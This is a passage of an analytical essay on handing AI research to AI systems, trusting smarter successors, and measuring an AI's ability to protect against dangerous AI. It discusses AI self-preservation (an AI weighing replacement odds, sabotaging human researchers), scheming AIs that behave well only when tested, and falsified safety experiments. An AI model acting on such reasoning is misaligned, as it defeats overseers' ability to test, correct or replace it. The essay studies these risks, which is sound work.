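Clymer thinks that passing the buck improves safety if the AI is more capable than the people it replaces in every way that matters to the task, and will stay at least as trustworthy throughout it. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish, and offers four arguments for it that developers could combine. The agents might be roughly aligned and keep each other so, for example by inspecting each other for signs of drift. They might be unable to break a system of mutual checks even if they were misaligned. They might already have done so much research under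 human supervision that more of it would be unlikely to change the decision. Or developers might give them incentives to behave, such as rewards for exposing misaligned agents.

Clymer compares AI with the people who would otherwise do the work, and does not claim that it would be absolutely safe. That is a sensible test for a company deciding who should do next year's research, but it is too weak for lasting protection, because AIs slightly more reliable than human researchers could still have a high error rate. He also argues by induction that agents that start out safe will try to stay safe, and that their methods for staying safe will preserve themselves. The induction works only if very little goes wrong at each step, and less at each later step.

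### An early handoff

Supporters of handing over early give an example of the pressure a company could face. A responsible company has a rival that is three months away from a software-only singularity, in which AI rapidly improves itself through better software without needing more chips. To deal with this safely, the company needs breakthroughs that would take human researchers 25 to 125 years. To make them in three months, its research would have to go 100 to 500 times as fast as usual.

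If people check everything, the company can't do it. Suppose the best methods of oversight let AI speed up research tenfold. Three months would then yield two and a half years of progress. AIs that didn't have to wait for people might think 50 times as fast, and going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AIs might speed up the work by another factor of 10 or 20. The combined speedup would be 500 to 1,000 times, before counting nights and weekends.

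The multiplication is optimistic. Extra copies help only with work they can do in parallel. If running day and night is worth another factor of three, each copy does about 37 years of thinking in the three months. If all the work has to happen in sequence, that is enough for the low estimate of 25 years but not for the high estimate of 125. Experiments are a tighter limit. If just 1% of the work has to run at ordinary speed, that 1% takes the whole three months for a 25-year programme and fifteen months for a 125-year one.

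The company could also try to get more time. One extra year would reduce the required speed-up from 100–500 times to 20–100 times. Supervised AI might help gain that year, for instance by finding evidence that convinces the rival or its government to stop. The estimate of three months could also be too short, or the rival could have setbacks. A company that hands control to a scheming AI in the first month would not benefit from either.

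Waiting is also dangerous, however, because a company that delays too long may need a more capable model to finish in the time that remains. Training that model uses up more of the time, and a stronger model is more likely to scheme. The case for an early handoff is strong if the company knows that its deadline is close and can't be moved, but companies rarely know enough about their rivals to be sure of this.

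### Trusting a smarter mind

An AI that wants to build a smarter successor faces much the same problem that people face with AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used mathematical logic to study a simplified version. Their agent acts only when it can prove that the action will satisfy its goal. To justify building another agent that follows the same rule, it has to prove that whatever the second agent proves about its own actions is true.

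*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the first agent has to affirm every judgement the second agent might ever make about an action, not just one of them.

Löb's theorem limits which successors an AI can endorse. In the version given by *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), if a proof system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true", then it can prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could prove it about "2 + 2 = 5", and could therefore prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So a consistent system can't endorse all of its own proofs. An agent can endorse a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor then needs an even weaker one for the next agent, so the proof systems keep getting weaker.

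There are partial ways around this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify building the next and none falls below a chosen level of logical strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also considers allowing the second agent only to help prove theorems, not to act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

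These agents are very unlike today's AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) already noted that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. A large neural network doesn't prove theorems before it acts, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly prevent it from building a successor.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which an AI has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself and still trustworthy and helpful. Part of the difficulty is unrelated to proofs, because the AI may not fully understand itself or its goals and so may not know exactly what it wants the successor to preserve.

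It also can't check the successor's decisions one by one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) restate Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's principle that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose choices its builder can't predict. The builder has to rely on more general facts about how the successor makes decisions. Similarly, chess programmers can expect a program to win without knowing what moves it will play.

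Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would be in.

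In their first result, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent chooses a policy for its whole existence at once, and that outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an alternative that produces the same behaviour without it and does just as well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But no real system could plan its whole existence in one calculation.

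The second result is for an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose twice between a green button and a red button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again. The proof depends on the assumption that the agent never gets into traps like this one, which Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable".

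So far the theory rules out one kind of certainty and offers no practical substitute. A protective AI can do without certainty if its errors are small and shrinking, but it needs to estimate them well enough to know when not to build the next generation.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

If a smarter successor is so hard to trust, an AI might decide not to build one. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this is the likely outcome. He reasons that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. It may have different goals, and it would be better at achieving them.

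Salib sees two problems with an AI trying to make its successor safe by copying its own goals into it. First, if an AI's goal is to maximise the paper clips that it makes itself, a copy with the same goal would compete with it for metal. Second, an AI's real goals may differ from the ones its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took a key, and always provided more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key. A successor trained on the same reward could end up with a different goal from the original AI's. The AI can't simply copy its real goals either, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

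Salib argues that what an AI does depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this danger, improve itself and align the improved version. He expects AI to acquire these abilities in that order, because most people can grasp the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and no one has solved alignment. Such an AI would stop improving itself at roughly human level until it had solved alignment, which would give people a chance to solve it first.

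He considers the alternatives less worrying than they look. AI would be likely to master alignment before self-improvement only if alignment were the easier problem, in which case people would probably solve it soon. He also thinks that the first few AIs able to improve themselves could agree not to do so, and might sabotage human researchers who tried to build something smarter. They would be doing part of a protective AI's job, though for their own reasons and perhaps with goals that are bad for people.

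Salib's critics point out that many improvements, such as faster chips, better knowledge and narrow tools, seem to carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. Salib accepts that some changes are less risky, but doubts that these would transform an AI's capabilities. Critics also suggest that an AI could change itself in small steps and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib, posting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, answered that a version whose goals had shifted would want to keep its new goals rather than revert.

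An AI may also risk building a successor that doesn't share its goals if it will probably be replaced otherwise. For example, if it thinks there is a 90% chance that its developers will replace it, refusing to improve itself gives it only a 10% chance of preserving its goals, so a successor with a 30% chance of sharing them is the better choice. Critics add that simple goals may be easier to pass on than complicated humane ones, in which case good AIs would hesitate more than bad ones to build successors.

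The strongest objections are that other AIs and human developers could still build successors. If 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build something smarter, the hundredth can still do it. Developers don't need an AI to want improvement either, since they can train the next model themselves or order the AI to help. Salib concedes that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels on their own. His argument is a good reason to expect some AIs to hesitate, but it can't be relied on to prevent smarter successors. A protective AI that declined to improve itself could also lose its lead to less careful systems, so it would have to stop them first.

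### Rules for AI that builds AI

In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval. They propose four safeguards, drawn from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and say when developers should have them ready.

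Two of these should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which giving up the agents would reduce the developer's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Misaligned agents could then corrupt the next generation by planting dangerous knowledge or goals in its training data, falsifying safety experiments, or failing to report bad behaviour when they evaluate other models. So the developer's staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and establishes that they are safe. The developer should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for instance by training a model without permission.

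The other two should be in place before AI agents can rapidly improve to a catastrophic level, meaning that they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Agents meet this threshold if they could get there quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, developers should be promptly telling their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems they use only internally. Their security should also be good enough to stop the most capable thieves and AIs that try to copy themselves out. Clymer and colleagues warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

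Human checks that work can make a chain of successors much more likely to succeed. With a 5% error rate in each generation and no human checks, a chain of twenty generations succeeds 36% of the time. If people catch and correct half of the errors, this rises to 60%, and if they catch nine in ten, to 90%. But such checks are hard to combine with full deference, in which people no longer check most of the work. A company could formally approve every successor, as the red line requires, without understanding any of them. Clymer and colleagues would let developers rely on AI to assess safety evidence only if the developers had a compelling reason to trust the AI.

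People also disagree about whose AI development the rules should restrict. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard, citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted from the safety document for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier AI research while saying that it would sabotage others who tried. Howard opposes slowing self-improvement, but he thinks that a company that wants to slow it, and has the best model, should bar its own staff from using that model for such research and let everyone else use it, so that the frontier doesn't advance. That would work only until someone else caught up, and access to the best model would help them do it sooner.

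## How could the capability be measured?

There is no standard measure of an AI's ability to protect the world, so anyone checking whether an AI had passed the protective threshold would have to build one from existing formulas and tests. Two general formulas for how well an agent steers events are a natural place to start. Researchers also have many tests of narrower skills, which are much easier to run but measure only parts of the ability.

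### Steering as a quantity

A capable agent can bring about outcomes it wants that would otherwise be unlikely. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quantifies this ability in bits. It ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them and gives each the probability it would have if nobody were steering the result. The agent's optimisation power is −log₂ *s*, where *s* is the total probability of all outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved. Each extra bit halves *s*, so an outcome in the best eighth scores 3 bits and one in the best millionth scores about 20.

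Suppose the chance of getting through 50 years without dangerous AI is 1/8 if nobody intervenes and 7/8 if a particular AI does. An AI that made the good outcome certain would score 3 bits. This one makes it seven times as likely, so a natural extension of the formula gives it log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

This is a small number for such a large achievement because bits measure how improbable a result was, not how much it matters. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position counts as exactly one bit.

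Comparing probabilities also gives strange results when the chance of success is already high, as a protector's would have to be. Comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) gives more sensible results.

| Change in the chance of 50 safe years | Bits, comparing probabilities | Bits, comparing odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.7% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 12.5% to 87.5% | 2.8 | 5.6 |
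| 50% to 99% | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 90% to 99.9% | 0.15 | 6.8 |

A more serious flaw in both versions is that they don't distinguish ability from position. A person who happens to be standing beside the right switch scores as well as someone who worked out where it was and got past the guards. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. That is partly right, but an heir may have done nothing clever to get the money. A third objected that the formula doesn't count attempts. A burglar who tries every combination scores the same as one who works out the right one, although only the second would succeed if the safe locked permanently after one mistake.

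Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and does not equate it with these bits. "Efficient" refers to the resources an agent uses, and "cross-domain" means that it must succeed at many kinds of task. He also accepts that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems.

Position matters for the protective threshold, which covers an AI together with its directors' resources and authority. But a measure that can't separate the AI's capability from its position will mislead people as soon as the position changes, for instance when a rival catches up or a friendly government loses an election. To separate them, testers could give the same AI several starting positions and compare it each time with people who have the same resources.

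### Averaging over every possible world

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a measure that covers all starting positions at once. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and rewards. Its universal intelligence is

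Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

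Adding up scores from so many environments makes luck matter much less. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and the player gets each note by answering "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing actions that are likely to succeed given what the agent knows. On their measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a simple program that learns which actions lead to rewards scores higher.

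Nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can compute Υ. Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition, not a practical test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant pattern, but people can check only for particular patterns, and someone could construct a very regular sequence that passes all of those checks. Similarly, an AI could pass every test on a fixed list without having the general ability the tests are meant to measure.

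The weights are a bigger problem for measuring protection. If describing our world takes 1,000 bits more than describing some simple game, the game counts for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times as much. An AI could fail completely in a world with nuclear states, chip factories and rival AI systems, and its score would barely drop. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. A measure of protection would have to give most of its weight to worlds like ours that contain clever opponents. Someone would have to choose and build those worlds, which would make the measure an ordinary set of tests rather than a universal one.

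### Tests of the separate functions

A protective AI has to find dangerous projects, judge them, stop them, keep doing so, and limit the damage to an acceptable level. Existing tests measure something close to most of these functions.

| Function | Nearest existing tests | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find projects | Forecasting questions; spotting intruders in a cyber range | Owners who change their behaviour to avoid this particular AI |
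| Judge the danger | Research tasks, such as designing tests for other models | Dangers that nobody has seen, for which there is no answer key |
| Stop projects | Persuasion experiments; attacks in a cyber range | Governments with their own interests, and retaliation |
| Keep it up | Long software and research projects | Decades of change, and the AI's own successors |
| Keep damage acceptable | Almost none | Harm to bystanders, and mistakes that nobody can undo |

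In a forecasting test, an AI gives probabilities for future events, and testers later compare them with what happened. This is hard to cheat on because the answers don't exist yet. But most of the events don't react to the forecaster, while people running a secret project will move it if they learn what the AI looks for. Secret projects are also rare. If one building in a thousand contained one, an AI that always answered "no" would be right 99.9% of the time without finding any of them.

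Persuasion experiments measure how many people change their minds after talking to an AI. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky suggests measuring the effect per dollar, such as the number of voters who switch candidates for each dollar spent. That measure suits an election campaign, but a protective AI would have to persuade perhaps a dozen heads of government, each with advisers and strong reasons to refuse. Success with thousands of ordinary voters might reveal little about whether it could do that.

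A cyber range is a practice network on which people or AI systems attack and defend computers. Testers can see exactly which machines an attacker took over and restore the network afterwards. But a real government could disconnect its data centre from the internet, and it might retaliate in ways that don't involve computers.

Research tasks come closest to testing whether an AI can judge danger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published new results on such tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.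 These two tasks are among the few tests that require judgement and have answers that can't be checked automatically. An AI that can't design a useful test of another AI is poorly placed to decide which projects to shut down.

METR has also measured research ability in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on an AI or on a person yields the same improvement. Above that budget, the person is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Some apparent gains disappeared when METR checked them.

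A measure in dollars would suit protection quite well, because a defender and its rivals both have budgets and the defender has to achieve more with its own. But METR's contest had a clear score and a fixed goal, which alignment research lacks, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

### Long projects and METR's time horizon

The best-known test of longer work is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which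 falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI's predicted success rate is 50%.

A curve of this kind has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. If *k* were 1, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Protection needs reliability of at least that order, so the published horizons say little about the part of the curve that matters most.

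The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the AI runs. AI systems usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR bases the human times on capable newcomers to a project, who may take much longer than people who know it. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

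The horizon has been growing exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the period and the tasks. The figures below come from the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, except for the earliest models' results, which are carried over from the older set.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
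| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR gave no margin of error for the 89-day doubling time, and its estimate from an older set of tasks was 109 days. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before the November update. That means growth of eight times per year, compared with about seventeen times for a doubling time of 89 days. The difference matters a great deal to anyone planning more than a year ahead.

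METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using before November. To find where an AI starts to fail, testers need tasks that it fails, and the January set had few long ones. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

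Adding longer tasks will not make each doubling of the time horizon an equal gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. This means a steady doubling time does not show that AI is progressing steadily towards some harder goal.

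Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the horizon reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require careful use of scarce resources, and few penalize mistakes. "Almost nothing" seems too strong, since METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. But the differences he cites do weaken the horizon as a measure of the ability to protect, because a protective AI would constantly face other agents and could make irreversible mistakes. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

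### Levels of harm in safety frameworks

AI developers already use capability levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks contain what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, which he calls a tripwire, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model until they are. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks. Google DeepMind's, for example, had a level for models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.

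Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire. The capability should be connected to a plausible threat, and reducing the risk should be hard enough to require preparation. Without safeguards, the capability should have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. It should be described precisely enough to guide testing, and it should be one that might appear fairly soon.

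His six candidates cover four fields:

- helping a non-expert to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, or helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging ones;
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for the same effect;
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources, or greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
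- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

These levels are well below the harm threshold, since a civilisation can recover from $100 billion in damage. That makes sense for a warning system, which has to go off early.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test anyone could run within a year or so. To test for help with weapons, for instance, an AI might guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Easier tests can check for skills an AI would need to pass the limit eval. An AI that fails an easier test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing one establishes very little. An AI that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably act as though it may have the capability.

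Neither the levels he quotes from the three frameworks nor his own six describe an ability to protect the world. Companies revise these documents as they learn, so one of them could add such a level, but it would not fit the format because his first criterion requires a threat. Automated AI research is the closest, because it could speed up alignment work, but it could equally speed up the building of dangerous systems.

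A level for protection would also need the opposite rule for handling doubt from a level for harm. When tests are inconclusive, the cautious assumption is that an AI is dangerous and that it can't protect people. The requirements differ too, since one route to catastrophe is enough to make an AI dangerous, whereas a protector must be good at everything the job requires. Developers therefore can't infer how well an AI could protect people from its place on a harm scale.

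Another approach is to measure features of the system instead of its skills. *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022) lists seven that might make an AI dangerous, including the breadth of its abilities, how opaque its workings are, how much computing power it has, and whether it understands that it is part of the world it is planning for. The essay warns against using human ability as the yardstick, because an AI that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion could start a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise pictures. It leaves measuring these features and setting limits to others. Most of these features would also make a protective AI more capable, so measuring them can't distinguish a protector from a threat.

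### Is an AI fit to take over the work?

The closest thing to a published standard for protection comes from work on deference, because AIs that people defer to would have to manage outside threats as well as align their successors. As a reasonable target, Greenblatt suggests capabilities and judgement that match those of top human experts in safety research and strategy. He proposes several ways to test for this:

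- Give the AI a field that people already understand, such as string theory, remove the relevant discoveries from its training data, and see how well it does the research again.
- Give it real safety work, beginning with small problems that people can check.
- See whether it can reproduce or improve on research that organisations such as MIRI have done but never published.
- Ask it for accurate forecasts when nobody has trained it to make them, give it plenty of resources, and observe how it goes about the job. A good candidate might train a copy of itself as a forecaster and then combine that copy's answers with other evidence.
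- Offer it an easy chance to gain something by misbehaving, and see whether it takes the chance.

All of these tests involve work that people can check, but deference matters most when they can't. So Greenblatt would also study how good behaviour carries over from one kind of work to another. Developers could deliberately train an AI with poor supervision on short tasks, then test it with much better supervision on long ones. If its conduct got much worse as the gap between training and testing widened, they would have reason to expect trouble on work that nobody can supervise. Ideally they could plot how alignment changes with a task's difficulty and length, though he doubts the results would be so tidy.

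The length of a test may be less of a problem than it sounds, because a test could last a fifth as long as the planned period of deference. If that period is ten months and the AIs work at 50 times human speed, a two-month test covers more than eight years of work at human speed. But people might then need months or years to judge the work, especially if it consisted of difficult conceptual arguments. Some actions, such as building a much smarter AI, are also too dangerous to include in a test.

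Greenblatt thinks these tests could give developers useful guidance but not high assurance. He expects testing to be messy if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have several years. He also assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming in some other way, which is a very large assumption, since a schemer would pass many of these tests easily.

### AI that knows it is being tested

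Evaluation awareness, an AI's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make test results misleading. A scheming AI might behave well only during tests. One with less ambitious goals might work out what people are likely to check and do only that part of the job properly. An AI with no wish to deceive anyone might still behave differently because a test looks unlike ordinary work.

Whether a score is likely to be too high or too low depends on what the test is for. An AI that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to do badly on a test for dangerous skills. If it wants power, it has a reason to do well on a test of its fitness to protect the world, and to seem modest and cooperative. High scores therefore deserve more suspicion on the second kind of test.

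Running more tests helps only if the AI's chances of recognising them are fairly independent. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is a schemer. Honest AIs always pass, while a schemer passes if it recognises the test, which happens 90% of the time, and fails otherwise. If it recognises each test independently, passing twenty tests lowers the probability that it is a schemer from 10% to about 1.3%. If it recognises either all of them or none, the probability falls only to about 9%. Twenty tests built by one team with the same software may be much closer to the second case.

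Greenblatt suggests two ways to catch an AI that reasons about what testers might check. Developers could try to read its internal reasoning. They could also deceive it about the tests, if necessary by building an entire fake world around it, and look for changes in its behaviour. The second method gets harder as AI gets better at spotting fakes. A fake world would need believable governments, markets and rival laboratories to fool a protective AI, and one inconsistency might reveal that it was fake.

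### Why nobody can test protection directly

A direct test would put an AI in charge of preventing dangerous successors and wait to see whether any arose. The test would involve the whole world and could be run only once, so there would be nothing to compare the result with. If the AI failed, everyone might die. If fifty years passed safely, people still wouldn't know whether the AI had prevented a dangerous successor or whether none would have arisen anyway.

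A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk has fallen, because a world with a 2% yearly risk has an 82% chance of getting through any ten years safely. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe years in a row, if the record of safe years were the only evidence. Near misses could provide evidence sooner, but only if the AI reported them honestly or people could see them for themselves.

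Success also depends on the AI's opponents, who keep improving. Testers can have copies of the AI play the attackers to see how it does against equally capable systems. They can't test it against a stronger AI that doesn't exist yet, and building one for the test would create the danger the test was meant to prevent.

### A usable set of tests

Testers could still learn a lot from a set of exercises with active opponents, built around the five functions. A reasonable set would contain at least these:

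- A search for secret AI projects that another team has hidden among thousands of ordinary computing jobs, with copies of the AI helping to hide them. Testers would count the dangerous projects it missed and the innocent ones it accused.
- A collection of models, some with serious flaws that independent researchers have planted. The AI would have to say which are dangerous and give reasons that people can check.
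- Cyber ranges with live defenders who can retaliate, and negotiations with experienced officials who try to get the best result for their own side.
- Projects that last for months, during which the AI has to train a small successor and hand over the work. Testers would check whether the successor behaves as well as the original.
- Penalties in every exercise for harming bystanders, and some exercises in which the right decision is to do nothing.
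- Repeat runs with different budgets, legal powers and leads over the opposition, alongside human teams with the same advantages. The gap between the AI and the people would show how much is ability and how much is position.
- Disguised versions of the same exercises, prepared by separate teams and mixed into the AI's ordinary work.

An average score would hide the most important failures. If an AI had a 90% chance of performing each of the five functions well enough, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 59% chance of performing all five. At 99% each, the chance of performing all five would be 95%. Testers should therefore publish a separate result for each function and give most attention to the lowest.

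Each result would also need an expiry date. If an AI is twice as capable as its nearest rival but doesn't improve, and the rival's capability doubles in four months, the AI will have lost its lead by then. Testers would therefore have to repeat the exercises at least every four months.

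## Which should be expected first, the power to protect or the power to harm?

Nobody has measured either threshold, so people who expect one to come first have mostly argued from what each task demands. Much of their disagreement is about how much of the protective work humans would do themselves.

### The containment argument

An AI protecting the world alone, against the will of everyone else building AI, would have to stop projects run by nuclear powers, keep them stopped, and survive whatever those governments did in response. An AI that could do this could overrule any government on a matter the government considers vital. A misaligned AI with the same abilities could also disable power grids, armies or anything else people might use to resist it.

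So any set of abilities that would let an AI protect the world on its own would also let it harm the world irreversibly. This holds even if capability isn't a single scale. For a system acting alone, the threshold for harm can't be higher than the threshold for protection, though the two could be the same.

Christiano makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's pivotal acts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In many of these acts, an AI laboratory gains overwhelming military power and uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and Christiano thinks existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence.

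The argument holds even for a very narrow ability. If every advanced chip had the same hidden flaw, and an AI could use it to disable AI chips but nothing else, the AI could stop every project for a while without being able to conquer anyone. But governments would start making chips without the flaw and would go after the computers the AI was running on. To make its protection last, the AI would have to defeat those efforts too, which takes broader powers than disabling chips.

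### What people can supply

The argument fails once the AI no longer has to act against everyone's will. If governments agreed to open their data centres to inspection, an AI could read the records, human inspectors could follow up anything suspicious, and officials could cut the power if they found a violation. The AI would need the skills of a very good auditor, but it wouldn't need to fight anyone. If it were misaligned, it could overlook violations or accuse innocent people, which would be serious but wouldn't by itself give the AI control over a government.

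Help from people lowers the protective threshold, but it can also lower the harm threshold. An AI that already holds the passwords to every data centre and commands the drones that enforce a ban needs much less skill to cause a catastrophe than one that would have to steal them. Direct control over weapons and networks might lower the harm threshold more than the protective one. It is safer to ask the AI for analysis, forecasts and designs that people check before acting on them, because these reduce what it must do alone without giving it much power.

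The containment argument is therefore strong against plans in which one AI imposes safety on an unwilling world but weak against plans that rely on broad consent. It doesn't establish how much consent anyone could get.

### Is there a weak act that would be enough?

The best-known argument for expecting harm first is Yudkowsky's claim that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. He argues that people would already have performed any such act themselves, and he gives two other reasons why a narrow AI couldn't do it.

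Yudkowsky's first reason is that abilities spread from one task to another. Developers can't build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skills. He likewise expects an AI that can do something large enough to protect the world to be able to do other large and dangerous things. His second reason is that developers can let an AI fail millions of times at a cheap, harmless task, but not at one that changes the world. The AI would have to apply what it learned in safe practice to a very different situation, and he thinks any AI able to do that would be too capable to be safe.

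He also expects little time for the attempt. In his best case, the period when only a few developers have AGI would last between three months and two years, and one of them would have to act before many others could build it.

Christiano rejects the search for a single decisive act. He thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly that misaligned AI is a threat, and by using up "free energy", his term for the opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. He expects early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, with many people involved at first, so no system would have to go straight from harmless practice to a world-changing task.

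These are good answers to the demand for one heroic act, but they don't settle whether the power to protect or the power to harm will come first. Christiano writes that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed everyone in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. He thinks AI will help with alignment more than Yudkowsky expects before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. But he agrees that AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, which would leave little time for many small steps to add up.

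### Could an AI solve alignment without being able to rebel?

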